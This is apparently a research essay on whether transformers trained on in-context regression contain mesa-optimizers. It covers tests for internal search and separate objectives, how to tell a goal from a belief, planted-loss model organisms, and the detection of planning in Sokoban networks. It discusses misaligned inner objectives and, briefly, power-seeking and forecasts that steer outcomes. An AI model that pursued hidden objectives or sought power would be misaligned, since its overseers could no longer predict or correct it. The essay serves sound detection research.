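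A network that passes on new tasks can also still fail on new inputs. If every output in a prompt becomes ten times larger, so does the linear construction's prediction, and its percentage error stays the same. But if the inputs become ten times larger, its fixed step size is far too large. Von Oswald and colleagues tested a trained layer on inputs with a different scale from those in training, and its loss again equaled that of gradient descent, which confirms that the two behave alike even where gradient descent predicts badly.

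The first version of Hagiwara's circuit has a similar weakness, because it includes the new input in its sums. With 50 examples and V = 1, a new input seven units from the average would almost double the circuit's value for V. If the outputs average zero, the slope would fall to about half its correct value. The mask in Hagiwara's follow-up prevents this. In the first study, Hagiwara drew the new inputs from the training distribution and left unusual ones to future work, so we don't know whether the trained networks share the problem.

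### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system partly by how it responds to disturbances while it is running, which none of the six tests covers. An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations toward a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so when something perturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, but a satellite does not, because a push puts it into a different orbit and it stays there.

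One of Flint's examples, a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, is similar to our networks. If we pause the program, replace its current estimate with another number and let it continue, it still reaches the right answer. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change.

We can do the same to a network that takes gradient steps, and the result depends on whether the network keeps w in its state. Suppose it does, as in the construction by Akyürek and colleagues. With steps of size 0.1 on the plain squared error, its guess after the first step is 0.80. Resetting this guess to zero sets the network back one step. It then moves toward 1.60 as before, if it has enough layers left.

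In the linear construction, the state does not contain w. For the new input x = 3, the answer slot holds −2.4 after the first layer. If we reset the slot to zero, the later layers still subtract 1.2, then 0.6, then 0.3, because they compute these corrections from the example positions and never read the slot. The prediction ends near 2.4 instead of 4.8, no matter how many layers follow. For the prediction to recover, we would have to alter the examples' remaining errors to match.

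So two networks can take the same gradient steps and make the same predictions even though only one of them corrects a disturbed guess, and the steps test cannot distinguish them. I find Flint's version more informative here because it tests whether later steps respond to the current guess, which is a large part of what makes gradient descent a search. The closed-form circuit has no such response, so if we overwrite its value of V, it computes the answer from the wrong value.

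Flint says that a feed-forward network that identifies faces is not an optimizing system. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus describe a difficulty with applying the definition inside a network. An image classifier takes in a huge variety of images, full of noise and irrelevant detail, and narrows them layer by layer to a single label. That looks like movement from a broad set of configurations toward a small one, but few people mean this by "mesa-optimization".

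The perturbation condition partly answers this objection. If a classifier is halfway through processing a picture of a cat and we replace its whole state with the state from a picture of a dog, it will output "dog", because it can no longer access the cat picture to correct the change. The network that stores w keeps the examples in its state alongside the guess, so it can detect that a new guess fits them badly. But a good classifier probably does remove small disturbances to its state, which Flint's account counts as a small amount of robustness. The objection shows that narrowing is not enough for optimization, but it doesn't establish how much robustness is required.

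In a review posted below the essay, Vanessa Kosoy makes a different criticism, that the definition leaves out learning. In her account, an agent combines optimization with learning, since it can steer many possible worlds toward its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. In-context regression fits this scheme awkwardly, because every network in the table handles many possible tasks without knowing beforehand which one it faces. All of them therefore have something like the learning component, and the question is whether any of them also optimizes. Kosoy's distinction also explains why the new-tasks test is misleading, because it measures how far the learning extends rather than whether the network optimizes.

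### Do the readings sit at different levels?

Perhaps the Bayesian and optimizer readings don't compete, because the first describes what the network computes and the second describes how. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a well-known version of this distinction in 1982, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The computational level covers the problem that a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that approximate this solution, and the implementation level covers how weights and units carry them out. In one of Marr's examples, a cash register, arithmetic explains why the order of the items does not affect the total for any mechanism that adds correctly.

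On this view the posterior mean belongs to the computational level and gradient descent to the algorithmic level, and both descriptions can be true. The single layer of linear attention is the best example, because explaining its answer takes both. On the running data it gives 1.60, while the ideal answer is 1.33. Ku and colleagues recommend using such deviations from the Bayesian solution to find behavior that needs an explanation at another level. Here the explanation is the fixed step size, which suits the average prompt but is too large for this one.

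Researchers can also make predictions at the computational level without knowing the mechanism. Wurgaft and colleagues sort research on in-context learning into work on what strategy a network follows, when in training it does so, and how the network implements it. Their formula uses the what and the when to predict a transformer's outputs throughout training, without access to its weights. Ku and colleagues give an example from language models. McCoy and co-authors reasoned from the training objective alone that these models should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. When McCoy's team asked GPT-4 to count letters, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, which people write less often.

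However, the two readings sometimes attribute different functions to the network. They then conflict at the same level, because at most one is right about what the network computes. For a network trained on the two-entry list, the Bayesian reading predicts 1.90 on the running data, while a ridge solver would give 1.33.

The Bayesian and optimization readings can also each be placed at either the computational or the algorithmic level. "Minimize J" states a problem and its ideal solution, so it fits the computational level as well as "compute the posterior mean" does. Updating a posterior one example at a time is an algorithm, so we could just as well say that a network minimizes the penalized error by Bayesian updating.

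The main question the levels leave open is whether the network represents an objective. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, call Marr's middle level "algorithmic or representational", and the 2019 definition of an optimizer concerns that level. Gradient descent and the closed-form circuit can both reach the least-squares answer, but the table lists only one of them as having a separate objective. People who agree on the function the network computes can therefore still disagree, at the middle level, about whether it is an optimizer.

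Better measurements of the function a network computes don't settle whether it is an optimizer either. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) distinguishes what training should produce in theory from what a finite transformer computes. It compares the network's predictions with Bayes' rule point by point, on tasks with a known posterior and too many hypotheses to memorize. This is a good way to rule out memorized templates, but a network that minimized J by gradient descent, with enough steps, would pass the same comparison on Gaussian tasks.

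*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that we learn almost nothing about a trained network from Marr's scheme until someone has interpreted the network. Before that, we can only say that its vectors are the representations and its forward pass is the algorithm, which is true of every transformer. It also notes that Hamrick and Mohamed applied the levels to the learning process. Gradient descent is at the algorithmic level there too, but as the base optimizer, which trains the network. Someone who combines the two uses could easily mistake a fact about training for a fact about what the trained network does.

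### One right test, a scale, or a choice of purpose

If we have to choose one test, the strongest candidate is whether the network has a separate objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to reach the doors in a maze, where all the doors happen to be red. In a new maze with blue doors, the agent might navigate skillfully to red objects that are not doors. To describe this failure, we have to say that the agent navigates well but toward the wrong target, which only makes sense if its navigation and its target are to some degree separate. A network without a separate objective can still fail on new prompts, but it would be hard to say that it competently pursues the wrong thing.

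The circuit is an awkward case for this view because it passes the test but doesn't pursue anything in the ordinary sense. Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that they are really concerned about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have such an objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Their definition is therefore a proxy for the property they care about, which weakens the case for treating any single test as final.

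Flint argues that optimization comes in degrees. Gravity pulls a ball to the bottom of a valley unless a barrier stops it, whereas a robot designed to get the ball there can lift it over the barrier. Many systems fall between these two, each withstanding more kinds of disturbance than the last, and there is no obvious point at which to start calling them optimizers. Flint concludes that we shouldn't expect every question of the form "is X an optimizer?" to have an answer. The networks fit this view fairly well. A network that stores its guess recovers from a larger disturbance if more layers remain, and one with an adjustable loss would be more retargetable than the linear construction.

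But nobody has a single scale for comparing them. *Searching for Search* suggests counting bits, so that finding one solution among 2ᴺ candidates takes N bits of optimization. Identifying one of the 256 tasks in Raj and Reddy's tree would take 8 bits. But a lookup table that identified the task would also score 8 bits, because the count measures only the result and not the process. Counting the tests each case passes works no better, since the gradient network and the circuit would both pass four, although they differ on every test of how they work.

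The last option is to let the test depend on what we want to predict. The Bayesian description is enough to predict the network's answers to ordinary prompts, so we don't need to call the network an optimizer. To predict the effect of extra layers, we need to know what steps the network takes and what loss they reduce. To predict what happens when someone edits the network, we need to know whether it stores an objective. For unfamiliar tasks, how broadly the network's method applies matters more than whether it searches.

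I find this the most convincing of the three. Its obvious weakness is that everyone could keep a favorite definition and call the disagreement a difference of purpose. But each use of the word "optimizer" then commits the speaker to a testable prediction, which prevents this. Someone who says that a transformer runs gradient descent on a stored w has to expect the later layers to correct the error if we overwrite w halfway through, and would be wrong if the error stayed.

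## What the answer changes in the search for mesa-optimizers

To detect mesa-optimizers in large models, researchers have to turn predictions like these into measurements, and they need networks on which to check their tools. In-context regression is much better for this than language modeling, because experimenters know the prior and the noise, can calculate the optimal answer to any prompt, and can build networks by hand whose every step they understand. If a tool indicates that a network minimizes J, they can check for an answer of 1.33 on the running example and then compare answers on thousands of other prompts. With a language model, they can't tell whether a tool's result is right, because nobody knows independently what objectives the model contains, if any.

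In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected that producing a mesa-optimizer with the systems of the time would probably require an artificial setup designed for it. Regression prompts come close to such a setup, since each one poses a new minimization problem.

Knowing the right answer still does not settle whether to label a network a mesa-optimizer. A tool that flagged every network whose output minimizes some objective would flag all six cases in the comparison, along with every other good estimator. A tool that flagged only networks in which someone could install an objective that no set of examples can imitate, such as absolute error, would flag none of them, not even MesaNet's solver layer. Both tools could be working as intended, so a detector's error rate means little until its developers name the property it tests for. They could also report the properties separately, for example that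 a network improves a guess in steps but does not store its loss in an editable form.

We could also infer little about larger systems from a negative result on small regression networks. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that pressure toward short programs favors mesa-optimizers, that pressure toward fast programs works against them, and that memory for intermediate results makes them more likely. *Searching for Search* adds that a transformer layer cannot pass information back to itself, so training has to learn a subroutine again for every layer that uses it. A two-layer regression network has little time to search and no way to reuse its steps.

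### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

Suppose a network answers 1.86 for the new input x = 1 in the running example, where the posterior mean is 1.33. We might conclude that it has the wrong goal, meaning the loss that its calculation minimizes, or the wrong belief, meaning the prior that goes into the calculation.

The network's goal could be to output the 90th percentile of the posterior, the value that w has a 90% chance of falling below. This value minimizes the expected loss if an answer that is too low is penalized nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The posterior has mean 4/3 and variance 1/6, so the answer is 4/3 + 1.28 · √(1/6) = 1.86. Or the network could minimize ordinary squared error but assume a prior with mean 3.14 instead of 0. The posterior mean is then (8 + 3.14)/6, which is also 1.86.

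On other prompts the two explanations predict different answers. The posterior variance is 1/(Σx² + 1), where Σx² is the sum of the squared inputs. Aiming at the 90th percentile puts the answer 1.28 standard deviations above the posterior mean, a shift of 1.28/√(Σx² + 1). The wrong prior mean shifts the answer by 3.14/(Σx² + 1), which shrinks faster as examples accumulate.

| Prompt | Σx² + 1 | Shift from the percentile goal | Shift from the wrong prior mean |
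|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1 | 1.28 | 3.14 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 3) | 6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ten copies of each | 51 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Prompts of different lengths can therefore distinguish these two explanations without access to the network's internals. Other tests would only show that something is wrong. For example, reversing the sign of every output should turn 1.33 into −1.33, but a network with either fault would predict −0.81.

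The same ambiguity arises in agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 20-billion-parameter language model walk through grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward it. We can't tell from the moves alone whether the model treated the key as worth having or expected to need it.

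Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained probes to recover the model's internal map of the grid, so they could judge its moves against that map as well as against the real grid. The recovered maps were coarse, but the moves were broadly consistent with them. This is a sensible way to look for wrong beliefs, provided the probes find the information the model uses.

### Why behavior cannot always separate the two

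The length test works because it compares only two explanations. If we allow any goal and any belief, it can fail completely, for a reason the statistician Herman Rubin gave in 1987. Rubin tried to derive rational choice from the weakest possible axioms, hoping to find a consistent alternative to Bayesian theory. *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991) explains that he ended up with Bayesian behavior. A person who satisfies the axioms maximizes a weighted sum of utilities over the possible states of the world, but the weights need not be probabilities.

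Let πᵢ be the probability of state i and Uᵢ the utility function that describes a person's choices when they know that state i holds. Multiplying Uᵢ by a positive number aᵢ changes none of those choices, so nothing in them fixes the scale. Choices made under uncertainty depend on

Σᵢ πᵢ aᵢ Uᵢ

and reveal only the products πᵢaᵢ. Someone who acts as if rain matters a great deal may think rain likely, or may care more about what happens when it rains. Rubin compared the problem to combining the preferences of several people, whose utilities have no common scale either.

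*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* makes the same point about the standard theory. The prior is unique only if we assume that utility does not depend on the state, which the axioms do not imply. Without that assumption, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences.

In the running example, we can construct such a case by keeping the correct prior, with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiplying the squared error by exp(3.14w), so that errors count more when the true weight w is large. The best answer is then the posterior mean under the prior multiplied by exp(3.14w). That product is proportional to a normal distribution with mean 3.14 and variance 1. A network with this goal and the correct belief therefore gives the same answer to every prompt as a network with ordinary squared error and a wrong prior mean of 3.14.

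Examining the network's internals would not help here either. For any setting of the network's weights, the average weighted loss on tasks from the correct prior is about 138 times the average ordinary loss on tasks from the shifted prior. The two training problems therefore have the same solutions, and gradient descent would follow the same path on both, apart from sampling noise, if the step size were adjusted for that factor. The difference lies in how the experimenter described the training, which need not leave any trace in the finished network.

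Rubin pointed out that we can add an assumption that separates utility from probability. For regression, a natural one is that the loss depends only on the size and direction of the error, not on w itself. This excludes the weighted loss but not the percentile goal, so the length test works again. The test still requires the network to interpret the examples correctly, because we could not distinguish a network with the goal of overshooting by 0.52 from one that treats the examples as understating every weight by 0.52.

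Regression meets some of the conditions under which behavior can identify a goal. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal, if the agent observes everything relevant, maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly. An experimenter can write any prompt, and the network receives all of it, but real regression networks don't optimize or generalize perfectly. Arghal and colleagues also cite proofs by Bellot and co-authors (2025) that a mismatch between an agent's internal model and its environment strictly limits what an observer can infer about its goals.

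### An order of tests

Tests of how the network calculates can still narrow down what it is. Tests that need only prompts and predictions are a sensible place to start, because a network that fails them badly may have no general procedure to look for.

Regression networks are small, so researchers can shift the prior by training a second network on tasks whose weights average 2 instead of 0. On the running example, its answer should move to (8 + 2)/6 = 1.67. If both networks answer 1.60, they are probably doing plain least squares. An answer of 1.67 shows that training determines part of the calculation, but it is consistent with either a learned estimator or a solver with a learned penalty. A prior that allows only +1 and −1 would also test for a fixed penalty, as in the section on non-Gaussian priors.

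One test is to change the input scale. Doubling the inputs and outputs in the running example gives (2, 4) and (4, 6), and the ridge estimate becomes 32/21 = 1.52. Gradient descent with steps of 0.1 now diverges, with guesses of 3.20, −0.32 and 3.55 that keep moving further from that estimate. If a network's errors match these in size and sign, it very likely takes steps of fixed length. An accurate answer is consistent with the closed-form solution, but also with a solver that adjusts its step to the inputs. An irregular failure suggests a method that training fitted only to the usual range.

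Researchers can also vary the depth, which works best on a network that applies the same layer repeatedly. If the answers settle at 1.33, that is evidence for a procedure that refines the posterior mean. If they pass 1.33 and move on to 1.60, that is evidence for an inner objective without the penalty. For an ordinary transformer, researchers have to train networks of different depths, which gives weaker evidence because each network may learn its own method.

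If the network stores its guess, a probe should find 0.80, 1.12 and 1.25 in successive layers. Researchers can then replace 0.80 with 2.00 to test whether the network uses the stored number, which the probe alone cannot show. If the later layers take gradient steps from the guess they receive, they will move it to 1.60 and then 1.44. If they only add corrections worked out from the examples, the guess will go to 2.32 and then 2.45.

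A failed probe is harder to interpret. *Searching for Search* warns that a network may search through something other than candidate solutions, so an investigator who looks for candidates in one format can miss the search. The linear construction is an example, because its state never contains w.

The last test is to try to swap the network's loss for another, using the edit suggested earlier for the linear construction. If the edit worked, the network's answer would move to the value that minimizes the new loss, such as 1.50 for absolute error. This would be strong evidence that the network represents its objective separately from the procedure that uses it. If the edit failed, it might only mean that the researchers had edited the wrong part.

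Each test needs several trained copies of the network, because copies can differ as much as Hagiwara's did.

### Networks with a planted loss

All of this would be more convincing if researchers first tried it on networks whose objective they had chosen themselves. They could train some networks on squared error and others on the loss that has its minimum at the 90th percentile, scoring both against the noiseless value w·x. A second team would then try to sort the networks without knowing how each was trained. In the running example, the correct answers for x = 1 are 1.33 and 1.86 respectively, so mistakes would be easy to spot. Adding networks trained with the prior mean at 3.14 would test whether the team can tell a goal from a belief. Adding networks trained on the weighted loss would test whether the team recognizes when it can't tell, because those networks should be indistinguishable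 from the ones with the shifted prior.

Training a network on a chosen loss determines what it should output, but not how it computes that output. A network trained to predict the 90th percentile might calculate the posterior mean and add 1.28/√(Σx² + 1), without any search. To test a method for detecting search, researchers also need networks whose procedure they know. A solver layer like MesaNet's could serve as a positive case, and Hagiwara's hand-built circuit as a difficult one.

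The planted networks may also be unusually easy or hard to interpret. Safety researchers use the term "model organism" for a network that they deliberately train to have a worrying property. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how interpretable such networks are depends strongly on how they were trained. If a tool works on networks with a planted loss, researchers should therefore check that it also works when they plant the same loss by a different training method.

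### Measuring goal-directedness

Some recent tools try to measure goals from behavior in a more general way. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a system as goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it optimizes that function. They compare two predictions of each choice d. One assigns it the probability

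p(d) ∝ exp(β · expected utility of d)

with β set to whatever value predicts best, and the other treats all choices as equally likely. The score is the average gain in log probability. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, with two directions to choose from, scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

Suppose a regression network in the running example must choose between 1.33 and 1.60, and its utility is the negative of the expected squared error. If it always answers 1.33, it scores 0.69, whether it gets that answer from gradient steps, a formula or a lookup table. It also scores 0.69 if it always answers 1.60, because the measure treats the worst possible performance as equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a change of sign would fix this, but no such change would make the score sensitive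 to the mechanism, because the measure depends only on behavior.

The score also depends on which variables the utility may refer to. If the utility can be any function of the network's output, every deterministic network gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding the system's own choices from those variables. They also prove that the score is zero if the system cannot influence anything the utility depends on. A regression network's prediction has no effect on w or on the true output, so any utility that depends only on those two gives a score of zero. Squared error can give a score above zero only because it also depends on the prediction.

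MacDermott and colleagues say their framework covers regression, but they tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares. They hope to extend it to utilities that depend on a network's hidden states, and they concede that reverse engineering might identify goals more reliably when the data change.

A system can also look undirected because it lacks ability. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt and co-authors (2025) address this by comparing language models' performance with the best their abilities allow. By that standard, the single layer of linear attention does as well as it can, even though its answer of 1.60 differs from the posterior mean.

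In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any of these measures can be objective. They ask how one would distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants this particular cheese, or wants it now. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They also trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes did better than chance. They conclude that most pairs of goals cannot be distinguished by probing the weights, because many different weights can serve the same goal.

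The experiment is good evidence that goals can't be read directly from raw weights. It is weaker evidence that the goals can't be found at all, since running the networks on a few well-chosen inputs would probably have separated the two groups. The regression example supports Rajcic and Søgaard only in part. They seem to be right about the weighted loss and the shifted prior, but the percentile goal and the shifted prior are objectively different, and prompts of different lengths reveal the difference.

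### Finding search inside a trained network

The most complete detection of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of it. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

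They first trained probes to recover, for each square, which way the network would later push a box off it. Control probes given only the raw board did far worse, so the first probes were not simply working out the plan themselves. Then they watched plans form and saw the network drop a route that turned out to be blocked. Finally, they altered the plans inside the network, and its behavior changed accordingly. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation.

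Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning mechanism in a similar network. Parts of its state, which they call path channels, hold the planned moves. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase its last steps so that another route can replace it. Erasing the memory held in the 59 path channels lowered the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Multiplying the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4 enabled the network, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 board.

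This is stronger evidence of search than any found in the regression networks, because the candidates are visible, the network rejects bad ones, and changing the candidates changes the network's behavior. Recurrence may be part of the reason, as Hubinger and colleagues would expect.

None of the experiments with these tools used in-context regression. Von Oswald and colleagues probed regression networks, and Raj and Reddy intervened on theirs, but carrying out the full sequence of steps on one network would be more informative.

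*Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, an unfinished write-up, looks for internal optimization on regression prompts. It gives Meta's language model Llama-3-8B 25 examples of a nonlinear function and compares its predictions with those of about two dozen standard methods. The model did better than all of them on roughly half of the prompts, and about as well as k-nearest neighbors on the rest. Good performance on this task is only a weak hint of internal optimization. The write-up considers it a strong one because nonlinear regression has no closed-form solution, but k-nearest neighbors fits nonlinear functions without minimizing anything, by averaging the outputs of the most similar examples. The write-up also finds that the model's preference among candidate answers changes sharply around layers 27 to 31, which indicates where the answer emerges but not how the model computes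 it.

### Fit to the prompt and consequences in the world

Some AI safety researchers doubt that regression networks tell us much about dangerous systems, even if we call them optimizers. They argue that most functions are safe to optimize, and that the danger comes from objectives that evaluate an output by the effects it would have on the world. A system with such an objective might seek power, because power helps with almost any goal of that kind. The squared error on a prompt gives no such incentive, because it measures how well a line fits some numbers, and the best fit is the same whatever anyone does with the prediction.

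The reply is that the 2019 definition does not refer to consequences. If it did, the gradient descent that trains the networks would not count as an optimizer either, since it only lowers a number. Those who give this reply accept that the regression networks are harmless, but they say the networks show that training can build an optimizer. This undercuts the claim that an internal optimization algorithm is too inefficient or unnatural for training to find. Training might still be more likely to produce objectives about accuracy than objectives about the world.

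The reply is right, but only if gradient steps on a hard-wired loss count as optimization, and it is least convincing for the single linear layer. The Sokoban networks are better evidence because their plans are about where boxes will end up, though only within a small game whose reward depended on where the boxes ended up.

The distinction between accuracy and consequences could also become less clear if predictions affected the outputs. For example, a company might use a network's sales forecast to set its advertising budget, which would then influence sales. Training a network for low total error over a long sequence of such forecasts could reward predictions that make later sales easier to predict. In all six cases, the experimenters generated the true outputs without regard to the network's predictions, so training could not reward such influence.
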